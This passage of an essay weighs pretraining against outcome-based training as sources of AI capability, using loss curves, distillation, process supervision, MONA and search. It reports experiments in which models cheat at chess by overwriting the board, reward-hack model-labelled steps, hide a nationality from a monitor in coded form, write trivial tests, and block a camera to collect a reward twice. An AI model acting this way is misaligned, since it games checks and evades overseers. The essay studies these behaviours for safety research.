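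Most of the models in these experiments have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion. Frontier models are much larger and receive far more reinforcement learning. A larger base model might have more hidden ability for training to bring out, or longer training might add more new ability, and we can't learn from small models which effect is stronger. For this reason, Byrnes warns against relying too much on the studies that support him. One of his readers asked whether anyone had given a frontier base model from 2026 a thousand attempts at current programming or mathematics problems. That would be a much better test, but few people outside the companies that train such models have access to them.

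### The improvement in bits

Byrnes's made-up odds for a difficult proof in *Foom & Doom 2* (1 in $10^{50}$ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% at the end) allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of training. Each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, so a stage that raises it from $p_0$ to $p_1$ contributes

$$\log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

bits. Pretraining then contributes $\log_2(10^{47}) \approx 156$ bits, and everything after it contributes $\log_2(300) \approx 8$. In Byrnes's later essay, a similar invented example gives 322 bits to imitation and 10 to reinforcement learning.

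The 156-bit figure depends heavily on the starting point. A network with random parameters writes gibberish, so most of those bits go into producing language and mathematical notation at all. A wrong proof of the same length would need nearly as many. If the proof were twice as long, the random network's chance of writing it would shrink to about 1 in $10^{100}$, and the number of bits attributed to pretraining would about double, even if the mathematics were no harder.

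Bits also don't show where human ability lies on the scale. Suppose a good mathematician would prove the theorem 10% of the time, while the model proves it 0.1% of the time after pretraining and 30% of the time at the end of training. Pretraining supplied 95% of the bits, but the model became better than the mathematician only during the last 8 bits. In this example, Byrnes could be right that imitation supplies nearly all of a model's ability, and the model would still need later training to become superhuman.

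A reader of Byrnes's essay made the related objection that many of the bits a model learns in pretraining encode facts, such as which pastry the bakery Baker Brun is known for, while a general method of reasoning or a goal might take very few bits to describe. Byrnes largely agreed, but replied that pretraining shapes goals too. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has learned something close to a goal from people, and could act on it if it had the means.

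If someone can check proofs, repeated attempts can also make up for the 8 bits. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will probably find a correct proof within a thousand attempts, and the checker can pick it out. In the 20-step problem, by contrast, raising the success rate per step from 10% to 95% is worth just over 3 bits per step, or 65 bits in total. Unless something can check the steps along the way, making up for those bits would take more than $10^{19}$ attempts. A person who got each step right 90% of the time would solve the problem 12% of the time. The trained model would solve it about three times as often as that person, and the untrained model would almost never solve it.

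## How much of frontier progress comes from better prediction

The leading companies train much larger base models than those in these experiments and follow them with far more reinforcement learning. Until late 2026, they rarely published data that could separate the effects of the two. On November 22 of that year, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's base models have predicted text since GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own record twelve days later.

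Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods behind modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If the intelligence behind the superhuman results of 2026 came from better prediction, and the other methods only put it to use, then Byrnes was wrong to think that imitation can't take a system far beyond people.

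### What log-perplexity measures

Pachocki's measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the next-token loss that pretraining lowers, averaged over the tokens in a test text.

The test text has to be new to the model, because otherwise the model could score well from memory. OpenAI uses its own internal code. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among the company's researchers, quotes one of them calling this code their best test because they know it isn't publicly available.

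According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Raising $e$ to the power of minus the log-perplexity gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct token. This is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, 47% for the model at 0.76 and about 50% for a model between 0.68 and 0.70.

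These small drops in loss add up over a whole text. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 per token makes a typical program of 1,000 tokens $e^{150}$ times as probable, or about $10^{65}$ times. We can't tell from an average which tokens account for this. Much of any program, such as its closing brackets, is easy to predict. If one token in five accounted for all of the loss, the same drop would raise the probability the model typically gives those tokens from 1.1% to 2.2%.

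Pachocki also describes a predictor as a compressor. A token the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token it gave one quarter takes two, so better predictions make shorter files. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors that keep their inputs in order, up to a small constant error. It also cites earlier experiments in which models that compressed text better tended to score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so OpenAI's data isn't the only evidence linking prediction to ability.

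### Three flat years and a steep one

OpenAI's loss barely moved for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and other changes in post-training, the stages after pretraining. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss.

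The loss began falling faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fits the figures with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later one.

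Cotra and colleagues left an unreleased internal model out of the fit and discuss what further data would help interpret the change. The steep part of the line covers less than a year and only a few models. It also shows results for only one company's models on one fixed set of code, which OpenAI acknowledges is small.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous reader of METR's work, attributes the acceleration to OpenAI fixing a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years. gw argues that OpenAI then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep slope partly reflects catching up and may not last.

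The flat stretch might also be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model whose total error on a file is 910 has a loss of 0.91 if the file contains 1,000 tokens, but 0.96 if it contains 950. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for this. If it didn't, its base models may have improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the chart shows, and post-training would account for somewhat less of the progress.

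### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. Each company measures loss on its own data, so we can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

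Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
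| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had no large-scale training in reasoning, so the difference between them is a rough guide to the value of better prediction. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its score is 10 points higher. o3, which OpenAI trained heavily on reasoning, scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. All three models came after the change of tokenizer, so it shouldn't affect the comparison.

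Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

An artificial example shows why there is no upper bound. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, imagines a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, so its log-perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Less obvious choices can also shift log-perplexity. The summary of Kaplan's argument in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. Such a limit would miss gains from reinforcement learning, developers could change the measured loss through their training setup or the format of the test, and the limit could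 encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning.

Some of o3's 22 points may come from the long chain of reasoning it writes before it answers, rather than from reinforcement learning. According to Pachocki, such reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, so its benefit doesn't appear in the loss either. The research group Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another. This makes their effects hard to separate. The effects also depend on one another, since the experiments on smaller models suggest that a base model often just repeats itself when it writes a longer answer.

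The timing suggests that the whole package matters a great deal. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026 that this speed-up was at first mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar in 2024, but their rate of improvement also roughly doubled in late 2025. Others credited that later change to AI assistance with programming, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic took up later. That explanation fits the pattern well, because each company sped up once, by about the same factor and more than a year apart, though two cases aren't many.

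But Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. One explanation it offers is that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on work under such tight limits. If so, much of the gain from this training may be limited to the kinds of task developers train on, whereas better prediction might help more generally.

### Holding prediction fixed

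Four OpenAI models and three from Anthropic are a small sample. Ivanov took a more systematic approach with 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov ran their base models on text from after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. Then he fitted the equation

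$$\text{score} = a + b\,\ell + c\,t$$

where $\ell$ is the base model's log-perplexity, $t$ is the finished model's release date and the score is on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The number of interest is $c$, the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict equally well.

Models at a fixed perplexity improved by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ivanov therefore estimates that models at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

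Ivanov got nearly the same result with code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, which also helps answer an objection to OpenAI's chart. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that newer models train on more code, so their loss might fall without much general improvement.

The 52% comes from $c$, which includes everything that improved with time apart from the base model's predictions, so it isn't the share of progress due to outcome-based training alone. Besides reinforcement learning, $c$ could include better examples for fine-tuning, answers copied from stronger models or longer reasoning, and some of these are imitation. The estimate also leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, because all 19 models were reasoning models.

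Part of the other half also comes indirectly from outcome training, because a base model can predict better when its corpus includes text that an earlier, outcome-trained model wrote.

Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading closed models, whose developers may divide their effort differently. The data also cover only 18 months, when open-weight developers were free to improve everything at once. If a rule had held perplexity fixed, they would have put more work into other improvements, and $c$ might have been larger. The estimate changed more when Ivanov looked at models from a single company, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

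### The mathematical results of 2026

General benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about superhuman ability. The mathematical results are more direct, because the models proved things that no mathematician had managed to. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, includes two results about prime numbers. The best published result had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped lower this to 186. It also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

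In its announcement, OpenAI credits Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but doesn't say how much computing power went into each or how well Astra's base model did before the later stages. OpenAI released the proofs with only a shortened version of Astra's reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report, has a section on cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. One would expect such reasoning after a lot of graded training, but it doesn't show what that training contributed to the proofs.

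Aubard (2026) notes in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that Pachocki links the start of the groundbreaking mathematics to a log-perplexity of about 0.76 but doesn't name the model. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Even if this guess is right, it identifies only the base model. The amount of outcome-based training that followed could have been modest or enormous.

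Search is the third ingredient. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about a century of work by one agent. Search on this scale works in mathematics because a computer can check a finished proof, so one success among thousands of failures is enough. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss does not include this search.

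According to Faisal, Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Much of their progress must therefore have come from better methods rather than larger budgets. But the figure doesn't show whether those methods improved pretraining or reinforcement learning. Google had not published a loss curve by November 30, when Don't Worry About the Vase called on both Google and Anthropic to publish one.

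Broadly, pretraining gave the model the mathematical knowledge and most of the techniques for a result like Navier–Stokes, reinforcement learning made it better at choosing among those techniques over a long argument, and search let it make a very large number of attempts. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives access to it, and surrounding software applies it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much each part contributed, or published what the same base model could do with the same search but no outcome-based training.

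### Why loss can track results without being enough

Pachocki is probably right that better prediction mattered for these results. Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI added a lot of reinforcement learning to base models with a loss of around 0.90, but the groundbreaking mathematics came only after the loss fell. This is a correlation, though, across models trained on both prediction and reinforcement learning. OpenAI may well have also increased reinforcement learning and search as prediction improved, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

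We should also expect a close correlation if outcome-based training is essential but works only on a good base model. A model learns nothing from a hard problem when all its attempts fail, so a better base model, which fails less often, will learn far more from the same reinforcement learning. The base model's lower loss would then predict its later success very well, even if it could never have succeeded without that training.

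OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning also doesn't show that better prediction couldn't have replaced it. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o from a 0.028 drop in loss. If that rate held, a model without o3's training in reasoning would match o3 at a loss of about 0.84, and OpenAI has since gone well below that. Two models are a poor basis for a forecast, and GPT-4.5 also had some reward-based training. But the published figures don't rule out that better prediction would reach o3's performance more slowly.

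OpenAI could test this directly by taking the base model with a loss of 0.76, fine-tuning it only on examples that people wrote, and giving it the same thousands of agents and the same proof checker. If the model still proved new theorems, prediction and search would be enough for superhuman mathematics, at least where a computer can check the answer.

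## Whether distillation, process supervision and search avoid outcome-based training

Developers can try to surpass human examples without rewarding a model for its results. They can train it to copy a stronger model (distillation), reward each step that looks sound (process supervision), or let it make many attempts and pick the best (search). All three methods need information about what works. If that information comes from results and ends up in the model's weights, the method is still outcome-based training.

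### Copying a stronger model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student learns from them with the ordinary next-token loss. A richer version also uses the probabilities that the teacher gave to tokens it didn't write. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the student then minimizes

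$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} P_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. If the teacher gave each of two words a probability of one half, the student can learn this from a single example. Neither version contains a reward, so distillation is imitation learning with a machine as the demonstrator.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares distillation directly with training on outcomes. DeepSeek first trained a large base model purely on outcomes, rewarding correct final answers and proper formatting. Its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. While building the finished model, R1, the company had an intermediate version write several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 samples of reasoning, to which DeepSeek added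 about 200,000 on tasks like writing and translation. It then took a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained one copy to imitate these samples and another directly on outcomes for more than 10,000 steps. These are the percentages of problems each copy solved on the first try:

| Test | Trained on outcomes | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
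| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Even a student with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, three times as many as GPT-4o. So a model can become much better at mathematics by imitation than by receiving rewards itself. But the students imitated a model that had gained its skill through rewards, and they learned only from attempts that had passed a check. They also scored lower than R1, which solved 79.8%. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical, but that exceeding human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

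Distillation therefore moves the outcome-based training to another model, the teacher. The student could still be safer if it learned the teacher's skill without its instrumental drives.

### Whether traits pass along with skill

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Researchers give the teacher instructions saying that it loves cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and discard any output that mentions the trait. They train the student, another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs, then ask it 50 questions such as what its favorite animal is. The student often names cats more than it did before training. Blank and colleagues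 propose that the instructions work roughly like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal state, and that the student learns to add a similar one.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether students pick up cheating, which is closer to seeking resources than liking cats is. In their test, a model plays chess against a strong program and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the state of the board. They searched for a vector that made the teacher cheat, scoring candidates on games won and on how serious the cheating was. The teacher's cheating therefore came from selection by results, although that selection shaped one vector and not the whole network. Three students then trained on 100,000 of this teacher's number sequences, learning to match its probabilities. They cheated or tried to in 58.3% of their games, compared with 10.9%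 for the original model. Students of teachers that hadn't been made to cheat did so in at most 7.3%.

A student can also acquire skills this way. In another of their experiments, a student improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters by imitating a teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The teacher scored 95.2%.

These effects are fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues point out that the experiments on open models use LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on to the network instead of the original weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the instructions it had trained with, but only 12.9% of the time without them,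 not much above the original model's 8.9%. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA, so their cheating result may not carry over to training all the weights.

The teacher and student usually also have to start from the same base model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model from a different family on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it learned nothing about counting. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that a student picks up the teacher's bias from odd patterns in the data only if the same bias would produce those patterns in its own network. This would also explain why paraphrasing the data destroys the effect. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects, as they do in commercial distillation.

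It is also hard to tell what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that a student that keeps naming owls may have acquired the teacher's preference for owls or only the concept of an owl. The difference matters for instrumental drives because a model could mention money more often without trying to get any.

Ordinary distillation can pass on a teacher's dispositions without a hidden channel. The teacher's written reasoning contains its plans, its persistence and any shortcuts it takes, and the student learns to write the same things. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which a student picked up a teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every case of the teacher acting on them from the training data. None of these experiments tested for instrumental drives in particular, but they are enough to reject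 the assumption that a student learns a teacher's skills without its dispositions.

### Successful attempts in the next model's corpus

According to Forethought, some companies run their models on checkable problems, keep the reasoning that succeeded, and mix it into the pretraining data of later models. The new model learns with the ordinary pretraining loss and never receives a reward, but this is still similar to training on rewards. If the policy gradient from earlier uses a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with the baseline $b$ set to zero, failed attempts contribute nothing and every token of a successful attempt has a weight of 1, as in next-token training on the successful attempts. So when a model trains on its own successes, its first step is a policy gradient step, apart from how much weight each problem gets.

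A successor with different weights doesn't take exactly this step, and one round of filtering selects less strongly than thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the filter adds only four bits of information to each attempt it keeps, while R1's samples averaged more than 5,000 tokens. From such a sample, the successor therefore mostly learns how the earlier model writes and reasons. If outcome-based training shaped the earlier model, the successor learns the effects of that training too.

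This makes it hard to find a recent base model that has learned nothing from outcomes. DeepSeek's researchers faced this problem when trying to show that rewards alone can teach a model to reason at length. They repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model whose training data couldn't contain a reasoning model's output, because it was released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Training on outcomes brought it to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned in the ordinary way.

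### Learning from its own confidence

A model can also be trained on its own answers. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, had a base model answer 500 mathematics problems by power sampling, which favors complete answers to which the model assigns high probability. Without checking whether the answers were correct, they then trained the model with the ordinary next-token loss to give such answers directly.

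Distillation raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 50.8% to 64.3% with ordinary sampling. At a low temperature, the original model scored 68.3% and the distilled student scored 72.2%, so distillation added about four points beyond the gain from lowering the temperature.

Tomihari and Sato also worked out when this helps. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $p$ is the base model and $p_\alpha$ is its power distribution with exponent $\alpha$, the expected score changes with $\alpha$ at the rate

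$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[r^*] = \operatorname{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(r^*, \log p\big)$$

The score rises if the model tends to give correct answers higher probability than wrong ones, and falls if it tends to do the opposite. Suppose a question has two possible answers. With $\alpha = 4$, a probability of 0.6 on the right answer becomes 0.84, and a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.16. A network with random weights became more confident under the same treatment but still solved nothing.

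Self-distillation of this kind uses no information about results. It can make a model act more consistently on what pretraining taught it, but without that information it can't reveal that a confident answer is wrong.

### Rewarding sound steps

Process supervision rewards each step that is judged sound, whatever the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with outcome-based training on grade-school problems, using a base model with 70 billion parameters. A model that learned to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3% of the answers wrong, and one that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% wrong. But 11.4% of the first model's right answers contained at least one faulty step, compared with 19.8% of the second's.

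The researchers also paid people to find the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and trained a reward model to do the same. Rewarding steps that this model rated as correct lowered the share of right answers reached through faulty steps to 3.8%. Training directly on final answers produced about as many right answers, but in the best model trained this way, 12.4% of them had faulty steps. These shares are rough because the annotators often disagreed.

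Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied step-by-step judging to harder, competition-style mathematics in 2023, and for a while it looked like a serious alternative to rewarding results. DeepSeek's researchers tried it for R1 but gave it up and used automatic checks of the final answer instead. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Human labels were too slow to collect at scale, and using a model to label the steps led to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

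More recent work tends to combine a reward for results with some supervision of the reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle by rewarding correct answers. To test whether the model used its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning short at different points and measured how much the answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning as training went on. On many tasks, the model had in effect settled its answer before it wrote any reasoning. An extra reward for reasoning that affects the answer, and that another model can follow, fixed much of this without lowering accuracy. This makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor, but the model is still rewarded for correct answers.

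Process supervision can also involve training on outcomes, because human step labels are expensive and developers often compute the labels from results instead. Uesato and colleagues tested a reward model that learned to mark every step of a solution correct if the final answer was right, and incorrect otherwise. Picking the step with the highest such score means picking the step most likely to lead to the right answer, so this is still outcome-based training, applied at each step. In their experiment, the reward model's scores happened to agree more with people's judgments of the steps than with the labels it had learned from. That is less surprising in school arithmetic, where a bad step usually spoils the answer. In a negotiation, a lie may produce the good result, and labels computed from results would then favor the lie.

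Human labels avoid this only as far as people can tell a good step from a bad one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder until they saw after the game that it was brilliant. Human judges scoring each move would have trained AlphaGo not to play that way.

### Foresight in place of results

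Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, accept this limit on purpose. Their method, MONA, is short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In a situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action $a_i$ that maximizes the reward now plus the rewards expected later:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's opinion:

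$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn to make long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee, because a later success never adds to the credit for an earlier action.

The MONA paper tests its method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but much higher on hidden, high-quality ones. In the second, a model rewrote loan applications and then decided on them. The applicant's nationality helped predict which decision would be rewarded, and a monitor looked for any mention of it. The ordinary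 model learned to pass on the nationality in coded form, but the MONA model didn't. In the third, a grid world, the ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could collect a reward twice.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive from its training to control what happens after the current step. This addresses the main problem, because most instrumental drives are about later steps. Electricity and money, for example, are useful mainly for what the agent does next. The agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, and it may have picked up long-term aims elsewhere, such as from pretraining.

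If the overseer's approval depends on how things turned out, multi-step cheating can return, which rules out several automatic ways of labeling steps. The overseer can instead put as much effort as it likes into forecasting results, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets or even research projects. They think MONA agents could be strongly superhuman, but acknowledge that these agents won't learn excellent strategies that no overseer can understand. For this reason they don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose potential for harm they considered limited in early 2025.

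MONA doesn't exclude outcomes, because the immediate reward can be based on one. In the programming test, the model was still rewarded when its code passed. MONA limits how far in the future a result can be and still affect the reward for an action, and how restrictive this is depends on how long a single step is.

### Searching with a fixed model

Other methods don't change the model's weights. In best-of-$n$ selection, a model writes $n$ answers and a scorer picks the one it rates highest. The choice adds at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, or 10 bits for the best of 1,024 answers. The model learns none of this information, so it is no more likely to find a good answer next time.

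Uesato and colleagues' results show how different this is from training. Their base model, given only five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Choosing by majority vote left 41.5% of the answers wrong, and choosing with a reward model left 27.8% wrong. They then trained the base model on the solutions that the reward model had picked, repeated the process, and again chose among 96 solutions. Now only 13.8% of the answers were wrong. The selection was of the same kind throughout, but in the last case its results had reached the weights of the model that wrote the solutions. (In both cases they had reached the weights of the reward model, which had learned from final answers.)

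Evolutionary program search goes further with a fixed model. It starts with a pool of programs, shows some of the best to a language model and asks for an improved version. It runs the new program, scores it, and adds it to the pool if the score is good enough. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works roughly like this. After many rounds, the pool may contain programs that the model would almost never write in a single attempt. Information about results builds up in the pool, where people can read or delete it, instead of in the weights.

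The combined system performs consequentialist search, like the program that picks molecules by their predicted binding, but the search doesn't change the model inside it. Someone who used that model for something else would get none of what the search had found.

Developers are tempted to train a model on what search finds so that it doesn't have to search for it again. AlphaGo Zero did this by training its network to imitate its own search. DeepSeek's researchers tried a similar tree search for language but couldn't get it to keep improving the model over repeated rounds, because text has far more possible continuations at each point than a board game, and it was hard to train a network to judge unfinished answers.

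### Amplifying human judgment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to reach the weights with better answers than any one person could give, but without using results. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of a model. The model then trains to imitate the person's final answer, and the person's next questions go to the improved copies. If $H(M)$ stands for a person who can consult model $M$, each round trains

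$$M_{k+1} \approx H(M_k)$$

Suppose $M_0$ imitates a person working alone, and each later model imitates that person with ten questions to ask the previous model. $M_1$ then imitates the work of 11 people, $M_2$ of 111 and $M_3$ of 1,111. In the ideal case, the model becomes a fast imitation of a very large organization whose members all think like the original person.

This proposal resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence, and it never rewards anything for what happens in the world. The case for it is still mostly theoretical. Small errors of imitation could grow from round to round, and large organizations do things that none of their members would choose. Some problems may not split into parts that a person can handle quickly, for example, when the answer depends on a concept that takes months to learn. The person might then have to search through possible answers for one that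 looks best, which would bring back the pressure that imitation was supposed to avoid. Another version trains the model to maximize the person's approval instead of imitating the person's answer. That may be more capable, but it gives the model a reason to find answers that win approval without deserving it.

### A test for borderline cases

Two questions sort these methods better than their names do: does information about success reach the weights, and through whose judgment?

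| Method | Does it reach the weights? | Through whose judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a reward-trained teacher | Yes | The check that trained the teacher |
| Pretraining on successful attempts | Yes | The check that selected them |
| Self-distillation by power sampling | Nothing new does | The model's own confidence |
| Step labels from people | Yes | People's, one step at a time |
| Step labels computed from final answers | Yes | The answer check |
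| MONA | Yes, but not from later steps | An overseer's forecast |
| Best-of-$n$ and evolutionary search | Not unless someone trains on the winners | Whatever does the scoring |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | Only what people believe will work | People's, with help from the model |

The first question is not enough on its own, because textbooks also pass on what worked, so pretraining on them would count as outcome-based. But people chose what went into the textbooks, and they would mostly have left out methods that worked by fraud. An answer check would not exclude such methods, though this matters little in mathematics, where there are few of them. Selecting training data by profit is more worrying. If a company let a fixed model run a thousand small businesses, kept the records of the fifty most profitable and pretrained its next model on them, the new model would never receive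 a reward. It would still learn from whatever had made those businesses profitable, including anything that their customers and regulators had failed to notice.

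## Whether open-ended discovery needs a test against results

A model that copies a teacher's proofs or studies the records of profitable businesses gets better at work that somebody already knows how to do. But people have also invented whole fields, such as chemistry and computer science, and built further fields on top of those. A model that learns by imitation might match or beat people at every familiar task and still be unable to invent and build on fields in this way. Byrnes argued in 2026 that such a model would be unable to, because a system can't learn by imitation how to keep learning.

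### A sealed box

Continual learning goes on after training, so new concepts build on earlier new ones. Byrnes's examples are AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess) and a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert. In both cases, experience permanently changes the learner, and the learner can work out things that nobody has demonstrated. He contrasts this with keeping track of information, which a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) or good notes can help with. No set of notes would give a 15-year-old the expertise that the person took 20 years to develop.

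Byrnes imagines sealing a large group of human geniuses in a virtual world for the equivalent of 100 years. By the end, they would have developed new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He doubts that today's language models would do anything similar in their place. If their weights stayed fixed, everything they discovered would have to fit into their context windows, and he thinks they couldn't understand a whole new science that way, let alone extend it. He allows that future models might reproduce the first minute of the human group's work, since people can't learn much in a minute either.

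### Copying a learner

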